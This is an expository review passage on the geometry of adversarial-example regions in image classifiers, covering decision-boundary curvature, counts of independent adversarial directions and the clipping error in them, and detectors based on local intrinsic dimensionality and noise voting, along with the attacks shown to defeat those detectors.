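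Fawzi and colleagues proved that similar bounds hold for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They defined curvature as κ = 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side at its most sharply bent point. The condition is roughly κ‖r*‖ ≤ 0.2m/d, which is stricter for smaller m. For a single random direction on ImageNet, R would have to be more than 700,000 times the distance to the boundary. In two-dimensional sections of real boundaries, they found curvature low enough to meet the condition when m is a thousandth of d, but these sections don't show how the boundary bends in other directions.

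Their experiments measured the ratio ‖r_S‖/‖r*‖ and divided it by √(d/m), so a perfect prediction would give 1. With m at 1% of d, the average over 1,000 images was 1.05 for LeNet on MNIST, 1.10 for LeNet on CIFAR-10, and 1.04 for both VGG-F and VGG-19, two convolutional networks, on ImageNet. They did not test m below 1% of d. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) tested fully random noise, measuring how strong it must be to change VGG-19's label in 1.5% of draws. The √d rule estimated this strength closely over 200 ImageNet images, with the same constant that had fitted a linear MNIST classifier.

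Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, put an upper limit on the chance of crossing a flat boundary at distance ε. For noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ in n dimensions, the chance is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

Researchers tested how isolated adversarial images are by attacking images and then adding 2,000 random changes to each. On ImageNet, the attack fooled the network ResNet-50 on 94.2% of images. When the random changes were up to ten times as large as the attack, only 2.5% of the vulnerable images received a wrong label even once.

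On two-class problems taken from CIFAR-10, random changes of up to five times the attack's length made the network misclassify 2.6% of vulnerable images at least once, and changes of up to ten times its length did so for 40.6%. At ten times the length, the formula gives a chance of error of about one in ten million per draw, so a flat boundary at the measured distance would have produced almost no errors. Either the gradient-based attack missed closer boundaries in other directions, or the boundary bends at that range.

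### Shallow and deep classifiers

Tabacof and Valle also reported that logistic regression seemed more robust than the convolutional network on MNIST, but their evidence is mixed. Weak noise returned more of logistic regression's adversarial images to the right class, while at high noise levels more of them stayed adversarial. The distortions that fooled logistic regression also tended to be smaller, with an average standard deviation of 18.3 on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with 23.0 for the convolutional network. In their conclusion, they say only that the shallow classifier seems no more susceptible than the deep one.

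Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, ran a similar test on MNIST networks of many sizes. They defined an image's *persistence* as the noise level σ up to which at least 70% of noisy copies keep its label. Some of their averages are below, with distortion given as ‖D‖/√784:

| Network | Accuracy | Distortion | Persistence of real digits | Persistence of adversarial images |
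|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, weak penalty on large weights | 92.09% | 0.123 | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| One layer, strong penalty | 86.89% | 0.278 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 97.61% | 0.087 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 99.22% | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.09 |

Fooling the single-layer networks took larger distortions, which supports the claim that shallow classifiers are more robust, though these networks also misclassified far more digits. Their labels were more stable under noise for adversarial images than for real digits. But for the convolutional network, real digits withstood over eight times as much noise as adversarial images. On ImageNet, photographs of goldfinches were about three times as persistent as adversarial images for AlexNet and thirteen times for VGG-16.

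Part of this difference may come from how far each attack overshot the boundary. If the boundary is flat, an image keeps its label in 70% of draws only if it is at least 0.52σ past it. For the single-layer network with the weak penalty, this distance is about a quarter of the distortion's length. For the convolutional network, it is less than 2% of the distortion's length, close to the 1% assumed in the example above. A fair comparison of two regions would start from images the same distance past the boundary.

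Bell and colleagues also measured persistence along a straight line from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial version that VGG-16 labelled "indigo bunting". Persistence dropped abruptly where the line crossed the boundary between the two classes. If the boundary were flat, persistence would be about the same just before and just after the crossing, so the drop suggests that the boundary curves in favour of the original class.

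### Predicting the nearest error from noise

Noise around the original photograph gives better evidence about the size of adversarial regions than noise around the adversarial image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from the share μ of noisy copies of a clean image that the classifier gets wrong. If the errors fill everything beyond a flat boundary, the distance d from the clean image to the nearest error is

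d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, such noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54, more than 20 times as far. An occasional error under heavy noise therefore implies that there is an error very close to the original.

To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies of each image were wrong, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. They tested networks trained normally and networks trained with added noise, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most images were close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors somewhat further away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture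 were classified as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an attack on the same picture that didn't target a particular label found an error at only 0.024, so the nearest error of any kind can be much closer than the nearest error of one particular class.

The formula fails for the defended MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues built. That network resists small changes, but it was only 78.2% accurate under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues say this is because the network learned to threshold pixel values, which cancels small changes without straightening or moving the boundary in the way the formula assumes.

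A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for error regions of any shape, but it limits the distance to an error from the noisy copies, not from the clean image. If a share μ of the copies are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of all copies are within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps the copies as far from errors as possible for a given error rate, and the five networks in the study came close to this limit.

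These results make the thin-layer explanation less likely. Suppose errors filled only a flat layer that starts at distance d from the clean image and is 2% of d thick. Weak noise would rarely reach the layer and strong noise would mostly overshoot it, so no more than about 0.5% of copies would land inside at any noise strength. But Ford and colleagues found error rates of 1% at about the noise level expected if errors filled all the space beyond a flat boundary. Some of those errors could belong to other regions further out, but the agreement across many images suggests that errors usually extend well past the nearest boundary.

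Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through image space. In several of them, an error found by random noise and one found by an attack were in the same connected region. A path within a slice is also a path in the full space, so these errors are connected there too. In a wider slice, an attacked image was connected to an ordinary test photograph that the network had also mislabelled "elephant". Not every slice showed such a connection, and in one the two errors had different labels. A slice covers only two dimensions, but Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, have since measured the boundary in many dimensions at once, and their results also support the view that adversarial regions are dense.

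## Counting independent adversarial directions around an image

Random noise mostly moves an image parallel to the decision boundary. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues looked instead for mutually perpendicular changes of a fixed length that each make a classifier mislabel the image. They used the number of such changes to estimate the dimension of the *adversarial subspace*. They explained the transfer of adversarial images between classifiers by arguing that two classifiers' subspaces are more likely to overlap when they have more dimensions. Paiton and colleagues later showed that the changes counted were not perpendicular, so the published numbers are unreliable. A better search also finds many adversarial directions, however.

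### How many directions can lean towards the boundary

Let g = ∇ₓJ(x, y) be the gradient of the loss at an image x with true label y. If the loss is close to linear around x, a change r raises it by about g·r. Suppose the label changes once the loss has risen by γ, and the attacker may use changes of length ε. A change of that length raises the loss by ε‖g‖cos θ, where θ is its angle to the gradient, so it works if

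cos θ ≥ α, with α = γ/(ε‖g‖)

The problem is then to fit as many perpendicular directions as possible within this angle of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues proved that in d dimensions, for α between 0 and 1, the largest possible number is

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

To see why there can't be more, let ĝ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let u₁, …, u_k be perpendicular unit vectors with uᵢ·ĝ ≥ α. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared components of ĝ along these vectors add up to at most 1. Each square is at least α², so kα² ≤ 1. Also, k can't exceed d, because a d-dimensional space contains at most d perpendicular unit vectors.

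To reach this number, we take the first k coordinate axes and the diagonal between them, z = (1, …, 1, 0, …, 0)/√k. Each axis has an inner product of 1/√k with z, which is at least α because k ≤ 1/α². We then rotate the axes and the diagonal together until z points along ĝ. Rotation preserves angles, so the rotated axes are k orthogonal unit vectors whose inner products with ĝ are at least α. Multiplying them by ε gives the changes to try.

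If α = 0.2, for example, there are 25 directions, each about 78.5° from the gradient. Halving ε doubles α to 0.4, which leaves only 6 directions, while doubling ε gives 100. Since 1/α² = (ε‖g‖/γ)², the number of directions rises with ε and falls with γ. Tramèr and colleagues reverse this in their explanation of the formula, where they write that the number is proportional to γ and inversely proportional to ε.

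The shortest change that works has length ε₀ = γ/‖g‖, so the count is (ε/ε₀)², rounded down and limited to d. A linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, has 25 adversarial directions when ε = 5ε₀. The "dimension" therefore depends on the budget as well as on the region. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) treats an attack's success as a function of both its budget and the dimension of the subspace it searches.

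The choice of subspace matters too. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) calls a subspace viable if it contains a large enough part of the gradient. If the gradients at different images mostly lie along a few shared directions, even a small subspace containing those directions is viable for most images.

### Directions found on MNIST

For their main experiment, Tramèr and colleagues attacked a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers and tested the altered images on another with four hidden layers. Each change had an ℓ2 length of at most 5, which is equivalent to changing all 784 pixel values by about 0.18 each. They tried several values of γ, the loss increase needed to change a label, because it is not known in advance, and kept the one that produced the most misclassified images. They measured transfer only on digits that both networks originally classified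 correctly.

They compared the gradient-aligned method with two others. The averages per digit were:

| Networks | Method | Directions that fooled the source | Directions that also fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Second-order | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fully connected | Convex optimisation | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected | Gradient-aligned | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | Gradient-aligned | 15.18 | 2.24 |

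The second-order method accounts for the curvature of the loss when finding the best change, then looks for the best change perpendicular to it. The curvature was so slight that the first change pointed almost exactly along the gradient. Changes perpendicular to the gradient don't affect a linear loss, so the search found nothing more. The gradient-aligned method avoids this problem by tilting every vector away from the gradient by the same angle.

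Convex optimisation searches only the region around the original image where the ReLU network is linear. After each success, it requires the next change to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. It found 47 directions for the most vulnerable digit, compared with over 200 for the gradient-aligned method. But for 70% of digits, none of its changes fooled the target network.

Tramèr and colleagues also drew random changes of length 5 from the space spanned by the gradient-aligned vectors. These fooled the fully connected source network 99% of the time and its target 89% of the time. For the convolutional pair, the rates were 80% and 63%.

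These rates make sense if the vectors were mixed with positive weights. If the loss is linear, any positive mixture of length ε raises it at least as much as each vector does alone. A direction chosen uniformly at random from the whole subspace would lower the loss half the time and raise it at least as much as one of the original vectors only about 16% of the time. The results therefore support a wide cone of adversarial images on one side of the original image, not a complete subspace around it.

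### Why the changes transfer, and when they don't

If the same changes fool two models, the models' boundaries should be close together. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by moving away from each data point in three directions: towards a real example of another class, towards an adversarial example, and in a random direction. In each direction, they measured the distance to one model's boundary and the gap between that boundary and another model's. The gap was usually smaller than the distance, even when the two models were of different types, such as a support vector machine and a neural network.

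An attack that goes well past one boundary is therefore likely to cross the other too, but one that stops just past the first may not. This is consistent with the poor transfer of the convex method, which can find smaller changes than the gradient methods. The gaps in adversarial directions were much larger only when the support vector machine was the source, probably because it consists of separate classifiers that each distinguish one class from all the rest.

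An attacker can find some transferable changes without consulting any model. Tramèr and colleagues took MNIST 3s and 7s and moved each digit a distance of 4 along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The digits stayed readable, though some had a faint trace of the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The researchers proved that under certain conditions on the data, a classifier that is accurate enough must be vulnerable to this shift. The conditions held for the linear and quadratic classifiers but not for the convolutional network.

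They then constructed a case in which transfer fails. On ordinary 3s and 7s, gradient attacks transferred between the linear and quadratic classifiers more than 60% of the time. They changed two central pixels to have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, which took the pixels outside the normal range of 0 to 1. The sign of their product then identified the digit perfectly. A linear classifier cannot compute a product, so it still relied on the digit's shape, while the quadratic classifier used the two pixels.

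Both classifiers were still easy to fool. Flipping the sign of the two central pixels fooled only the quadratic classifier, and the usual gradient attack fooled only the linear one. Fooling both required combining the two changes. Vulnerable models can therefore have different vulnerabilities, although the example is artificial and the group left open whether this happens with any real dataset.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) used this possibility as a defence by training the members of an ensemble so that their loss gradients point in different directions. This made the ensembles more robust to transferred attacks.

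Later work also found that transfer depends on the attack and on the pair of models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on the input can transfer, but attacks on a model's internal representation transfer only if the two models' representations have similar geometry. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that sharing the same underlying network mattered more for one attack, while pretraining and training data mattered more for another. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect a poorly matched source model rather than a robust target.

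### The same count with a limit on each pixel

The lemma limits the total length of a change. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, extended the method to an ℓ∞ budget of ε. They used regular Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually perpendicular and all add up to √k, where k is the number of rows. For k = 4, the rows can be

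(−1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, 1), (1, 1, 1, −1)

The method turns each row into a change to the image by repeating the row until it covers every pixel value, multiplying each entry by the sign of the gradient there, and scaling the result by ε. With four rows, each change moves three quarters of the values in the direction that raises the loss and one quarter in the direction that lowers it. With 100 rows, the split is 55% to 45%. With k rows, each change raises a linear loss by 1/√k as much as a full step of the fast gradient sign method, on average over random orderings of the pixels.

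The group searched for up to 100 such directions around each of 500 correctly classified ImageNet images. With an ordinary Inception v3 network, they found more than 50 for 30% of the images. They described the set of adversarial changes as a cone because a true subspace would include the zero change, which leaves the image correctly classified.

For another Inception v3, adversarially trained on single-step attacks, the search found no directions for about 80% of the images at budgets of 10/256 and above, but at least 90 for most of the others. Finding none did not mean that an image was safe, because training had bent the loss surface sharply near each image, so the gradient there no longer pointed towards the nearest errors. This problem is known as *gradient masking*. A single-step attack on this network produced an error rate of 26.6%, while the most effective attack transferred from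 other networks produced 40.8%.

Tramèr and colleagues had more success when they added attacks made on other, fixed networks to the training data. This lowered the highest error rate from transferred attacks to 34.0%, and only a small fraction of images still had many adversarial directions.

### How clipping spoiled the count

Adding a vector to an image can push pixel values below 0 or above 1. In the 2017 MNIST experiment, Tramèr and colleagues built perpendicular vectors and then clipped the resulting images, resetting such values to the nearer limit. Clipping changes the vectors' directions, so they may no longer be perpendicular. For example, the changes (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3) to two black pixels are perpendicular. The second pixel cannot become darker, so clipping turns (0.3, −0.3) into (0.3, 0), which is only 45° from (0.3, 0.3).

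Paiton and colleagues repeated the construction on 100 MNIST test images, measured the angles after clipping, and found no perpendicular pairs. MNIST is especially prone to this problem because over 80% of the pixel values in an average digit are exactly 0 or 1 and can move in only one direction. On an entirely black image, clipping would reduce the angle between two random perpendicular vectors to about 71°, since both could only make the image brighter.

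Clipped vectors can still be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. This is a weak property, because even a very narrow cone in d dimensions contains d linearly independent vectors. The count is informative when the vectors are perpendicular. Otherwise, the limit of 1/α² no longer applies, and many of the vectors may be variations on the same change, such as brightening the background.

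*Ensemble Adversarial Training* also clipped the images in its ImageNet experiment, so those counts probably have the same fault. The effect should be smaller on ImageNet, because photographs have fewer pixels at the limits of the pixel range and the changes were at most 16/256. Paiton and colleagues did not test the ImageNet version.

### Searching within the pixel range

To avoid the error, Paiton and colleagues made the pixel range and perpendicularity conditions of the search itself. They found the changes δ₁, δ₂, … one at a time by solving

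minimise 1/L(x + δₘ) + κ‖δₘ‖

subject to three conditions:

- Some wrong class scores higher than the correct one at x + δₘ.
- Every pixel value of x + δₘ lies between 0 and 1.
- δₘ is perpendicular to every earlier change, so δₖ·δₘ = 0 for all k < m.

Here L is the cross-entropy loss on the correct label, so the first term shrinks as the classifier becomes more wrong, and κ sets the weight on the length of the change. The first solution approximates the shortest route to the boundary, and each later one approximates the shortest route perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

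They ran the search on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, using two ResNet-50 networks, one trained ordinarily and the other adversarially. It found 50 directions for every image, at which point they stopped it. The table gives each network's accuracy after a change of the stated length along the first or tenth direction:

| Length | Ordinary, first | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, first | Adversarially trained, tenth |
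|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.40% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

At a perturbation length of 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was wrong in all of the first ten directions for every image. The adversarially trained network was 65.40% accurate along the first direction but 84.47% accurate along the second. Therefore, many of the images it could still be made to misclassify at this budget had only one adversarial direction.

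Finding 50 directions this way also suggests that the boundaries are curved. If a boundary were flat, the first change would point straight at it, and anything perpendicular to that change would run parallel to the boundary and never cross it. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so an exact search on a linear classifier could find at most nine directions. The solver is approximate and the pixel limits can alter the directions it finds, but these are unlikely to account for all of the other 41 directions.

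Paiton and colleagues also examined the space between the directions they had found. They drew 100 random directions in the subspace spanned by the first m of these and searched along each for the boundary. As m increased, the average distance to the boundary rose slowly and smoothly, with most of the increase in the first few dimensions. Occasionally, and mostly for the ordinary network, the boundary was much further away between two of the original directions than along either one. The larger WideResNet-70-16 gave similar results.

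However, these averages leave out every direction in which the boundary lay outside the pixel range. In some subspaces, this excluded up to 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. A more distant boundary is more likely to fall outside the range, so the averages probably understate the typical distance to the boundary.

MNIST was harder to search. The group found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the 500 digits tested. Most of the adversarial images lay in a thin region between the decision boundary and the edge of the pixel range. For the ordinary network, 90% of random directions in the six-dimensional subspaces reached the decision boundary only outside that range. This region resembles the thin layers that noise tests have trouble detecting, except that one side is the edge of the pixel range.

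Some of the later CIFAR-10 directions may not be adversarial. For the adversarially trained network, the changes became visible at about the twentieth direction. Paiton and colleagues note that one altered ship, at a distance of only 1.12, could be mistaken for a car at first glance. Another altered image, at a distance of 1.2, was still clearly a horse.

The 2017 figure of 44.28 directions is not a valid measure of dimension, and nobody has replaced the figure of 24.87 for transfer with one based on perpendicular vectors. The lower MNIST count in the new study does not show how large the error was, because the networks were different and the new search takes the shortest route first rather than maximizing the number of directions. The broader claim that adversarial images extend in many directions still holds, though the evidence is better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

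The finding that random mixtures often transfer also holds whatever the angles between the vectors, because it depends only on whether each mixture fools the target. The distances between models' boundaries and the two-pixel counterexample do not depend on perpendicular vectors either.

### How adversarial training bends the boundary

Tramèr and colleagues also reported in 2017 that adversarial training barely moves the boundary. Later studies contradict this. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the average distance from images to the boundary shrank steadily during ordinary training, but stayed relatively high when half of each training batch consisted of images attacked with projected gradient descent. The ℓ2 distance also stayed high, even though the attacks limited the ℓ∞ size of each change. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*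 (2018) found that further training on adversarial images moved the boundary farther away and flattened it.

To measure flatness in many dimensions, Paiton and colleagues defined the boundary between the correct class i and a wrong class j as the set of images where their scores are equal, F = fᵢ − fⱼ = 0. In an image space of n dimensions, this is a surface of n − 1 dimensions. Near any point on the surface, we can describe its shape by its height above the tangent plane there. The height and its slope are both zero at that point, so the second derivatives of the height describe how the surface bends.

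These derivatives form a matrix whose eigenvalues are the *principal curvatures*, one for each of the n − 1 perpendicular directions along the surface (3,071 on CIFAR-10). Each has size 1/R, where R is the radius of the bend, and its sign shows whether the surface bends towards or away from the original image. Restricting the matrix to a subspace gives the curvature within that subspace. Second derivatives aren't useful for a piecewise-linear ReLU network, so the group trained networks with smoother units.

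They checked their formula on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature is 1/r, and the average errors were below 10⁻¹⁴. They report that a formula Poole and colleagues used in 2016 fails this test. But the older formula's average error is 1/(rn) in every case listed, which is the error one extra zero would cause if the other n − 1 values were correct. Older measurements made with that formula may be usable once the zero is removed.

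For 50 CIFAR-10 images with ten adversarial directions each, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others at every boundary point examined. For the ordinary network, the boundary tended to curve away from the image on average. Curvature was greater in the adversarial subspaces than in random ones, which may help explain why Fawzi and colleagues could predict distances in random subspaces so accurately by assuming a nearly flat boundary.

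Adversarial training made the boundary flatter both near adversarial images and between pairs of ordinary test images. This result may depend on the attack used in training, since *Ensemble Adversarial Training* found that training with single-step attacks can leave the loss sharply curved near each image. In ResNet-50, adversarial training also made the wrong labels around an image more evenly spread for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, all except birds and ships. In the larger network, it did so for only six classes.

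## Detectors built on region measurements and the attacks that defeated them

If adversarial regions differ measurably from the surroundings of ordinary photographs, a program could use the difference to reject attacked images. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers built such detectors using two measurements, the dimension of an image's surroundings and the stability of its label under noise. The detectors caught most images from the attacks used to develop them but failed against other kinds of adversarial images, including some from attacks that were not designed to evade them.

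### Dimension from the distances to neighbours

In a space of m dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2ᵐ, so one can estimate the dimension of a dataset near a point from how quickly the number of data points grows with distance. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to adversarial images. If F(r) is the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of an image, the image's *local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero. This limit is m when F grows like rᵐ.

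In practice, they estimated LID from the distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_k to the image's k nearest neighbours:

LID ≈ −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k) ]

Suppose an image has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Dividing each distance by the largest and taking logarithms gives −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their average is −0.592, and its negative reciprocal is the estimate, 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 instead, the average is −0.080 and the estimate is 12.5. Neighbours at nearly equal distances give a high estimate because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface.

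Ma and colleagues expected the local dimension measured around adversarial images to be higher than around ordinary ones. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, so they should lie near surfaces of low dimension. An attack can change every pixel, and it usually moves the image off its surface in a direction in which photographs don't vary. The image's neighbours should then come from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

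However, the neighbours in this calculation are all normal images, so the estimate doesn't measure the adversarial region directly. If the first image above moves 5 units at right angles to a flat surface containing it and its four neighbours, the distances become √26, √29, √34 and √41. The estimate rises from 1.7 to 8.1, although the neighbours are the same. A high score may therefore only mean that an image is some distance from the normal images.

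### Detection results for LID

The detector computes a LID score at every layer of the network, using the distances between the layer's activations for the image and for a batch of 100 normal images. A logistic regression then combines the scores into one decision. Ma and colleagues trained the regression to separate adversarial images from both normal images and copies of them with random noise added, matched in size to the attack, so that it would not learn to flag any altered image.

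The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random adversarial image above a random non-adversarial one. Guessing gives 50%. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, the reported AUC was 99.24% on MNIST, 98.94% on CIFAR-10 and 97.60% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The best earlier detector in the comparison reached 95.35%, 93.77% and 90.66%. The fast gradient sign method was harder to detect on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 82.38%.

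A detector trained only on fast-gradient images also detected four other attacks on CIFAR-10, with AUCs from 82.30% to 93.32%. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that different attacks reach regions with similar dimensional properties. But they ran every attack at its default settings and left variations such as higher confidence for later work. On CIFAR-10, the scores separated adversarial from normal images only in the last, fully connected layers, and most clearly in the final layer of class probabilities. So the detector relied more on how the network represented its decision than on the shape of a region in pixel space.

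They also tried an attack that lowered the LID score while looking for a wrong label. It failed on 95.7% to 100% of images, depending on the dataset, when the detector used a single layer, and on every image when it used all layers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explained why this was weak evidence of robustness. An image's nearest neighbours change as the image moves, so the gradient of its LID score is a poor guide to lowering it. The search had got stuck, and images that evade the detector could still exist.

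### Confidence and transfer

The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting, κ, that determines how far the wrong class's score must exceed every other class's score. At κ = 0, the search can stop just past the decision boundary, and larger values push the image further into the wrong class's region. Athalye and colleagues made high-confidence adversarial images without using the detector. They changed no pixel value by more than 0.015, about half the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%. The LID detector passed 97% of these images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered test images.

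That detector had learned from other attacks, so training on high-confidence images might have repaired it. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested this by training detectors on the same attack that they would face. Some detectors saw images made at one value of κ, and others saw a mixture of all five values. The shares of Carlini–Wagner images they caught were:

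| κ | CIFAR-10, same κ | CIFAR-10, mixed | MNIST, same κ | MNIST, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.17% | 44.58% | 58.56% | 44.75% |
| 10 | 65.35% | 43.05% | 53.83% | 44.75% |
| 20 | 43.18% | 42.67% | 36.79% | 31.14% |
| 30 | 43.31% | 43.69% | 31.45% | 31.85% |
| 40 | 40.38% | 41.65% | 48.89% | 39.21% |

Even when a detector was trained on the same attack and confidence used to test it, it missed more than half of the adversarial images once κ reached 20. Mixed training removed most of the detector's advantage at low confidence and improved detection by almost nothing at high confidence. The AUC only partly reflects these failures because it averages over all thresholds. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 40, the AUC was still 82.87%, although the detector caught only 40.38% of attacks.

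The score doesn't simply fall as images move deeper into the wrong class. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the easiest attack to detect on CIFAR-10, at 99.78%, always took 50 steps and so probably went well past the boundary. Images may stand out when they are too close to the boundary or too far beyond it, and resemble normal images in between. A logistic regression draws a single flat boundary through the scores, so it would struggle with deviations in opposite directions. This would explain why mixed training did so little, though nobody has tested it.

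Lu and colleagues also tried transferred images. On MNIST at κ = 40, an attack that favours changes to few pixels reduced the target network's accuracy to 1.81%, and the detector caught 31.25% of the images. At least two thirds of them therefore fooled the network and passed the detector. The CIFAR-10 results are less informative about the detector because, although detection rates were even lower, the target network still classified most of the transferred images correctly. At κ = 0, for example, the network labelled 96.30% of the Carlini–Wagner images correctly, and the detector flagged 1.01% of them.

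Ma and colleagues had presented LID as a way to characterise adversarial regions, not as a finished defence, but the corrections affect that use too. Athalye and colleagues asked whether high LID is a property of all adversarial images or a by-product of certain attacks. Their own adversarial images had LID scores like those of normal images, which rules out the first possibility.

### Voting among noisy copies

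The second group of detectors relied on noise, which Tabacof and Valle had used to test how isolated adversarial images are. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) sampled 10,000 random points in a small hypercube around each of several adversarial MNIST digits. For most of the digits, the network gave the true label to a majority of the points. They therefore proposed *region-based classification*, which gives an image the label that the network assigns most often to random points nearby.

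If the boundary were flat, noise could move at most half of an image's copies across it. The success of voting therefore suggests that the boundary curves around these images, with the correct class occupying most of the space around them.

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, looked for images further inside the wrong class. They required each image to stay misclassified after small shifts in many directions, while keeping the overall change as small as possible. They then tested region-based classification, with 100 points per vote, on 100 images from each dataset:

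| Images | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 93% |
| Smallest-change attack | 95% | 71% |
| Attack with a margin | 1% | 5% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 16% | 16% |

On CIFAR-10, the margin raised the average change only from 0.82 to 1.13 on the 0-to-255 scale. On MNIST, the change roughly doubled and became visible, but the digits were still easy to read. The defence also failed against the fast gradient sign method, which is not designed to produce images that resist noise. The method changes images much more than necessary, so they tend to land well past the boundary. Cao and Gong's measurement was accurate for images at the edge of an adversarial region, but the region also contains points where most of the surrounding points get the wrong label.

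He and colleagues then measured how far each image was from a boundary in up to 1,000 random perpendicular directions on CIFAR-10, and in all 784 dimensions on MNIST. Images with a margin were further from boundaries than smallest-change images, but usually closer than unaltered ones. In most directions, crossing the first boundary around an adversarial image led to the same class. A neural network trained on these distances and neighbouring classes could distinguish margin images from unaltered ones, with at least 90.4% accuracy on an ordinary MNIST classifier, regardless of the proportions of the two kinds.

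The accuracy of a detector using this wider measurement still depended on which attack supplied its training images. With ordinary classifiers, a detector trained on smallest-change images missed 74.1% of margin images on MNIST and 56.8% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, even a detector trained on fast-gradient images missed 41% of them and wrongly flagged 39% of unaltered photographs, which is little better than guessing. He and colleagues left open whether a better attack could imitate the boundaries around ordinary images. Their detector took up to about 70 seconds per image.

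### Changes in class scores under noise

A vote uses only the labels of the noisy copies. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used the class scores as well, since noise can move an adversarial image's scores towards the correct class without changing its label. Let y be the predicted class, i another class, and z the scores. Their test measures how much noise η reduces the lead of y over i, on average:

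Δᵢ = E[zᵢ(x + η) − z_y(x + η)] + [z_y(x) − zᵢ(x)]

The test standardises this value for each pair of classes and rejects the image if any class gains too much. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.1% of images made with projected gradient descent and flagged 0.2% of ordinary images. On five ImageNet networks, it caught at least 99.6%. Roth and colleagues described adversarial images as sitting in a cone surrounded by the correct class. When they tried an attack that averaged over the same noise as the test, detection fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false alarms.

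Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explained these results by considering the two terms in the formula separately. The first term is minus the predicted class's average lead after noise, and the second is its lead before noise. Suppose an ordinary image leads by 10 before noise and by 8 after it, so Δ is 2. An adversarial image just past the boundary might lead by 1 before noise and trail by 4 after it, so Δ is 5. An image from an attack that maximises confidence might lead by 20 before noise and by 12 after it, so Δ is 8. The test would catch the first adversarial image because it trails after noise, and the second because its lead before noise is so large. An adversarial image with leads of 10 and 8 would pass because its Δ would be the same as the ordinary image's.

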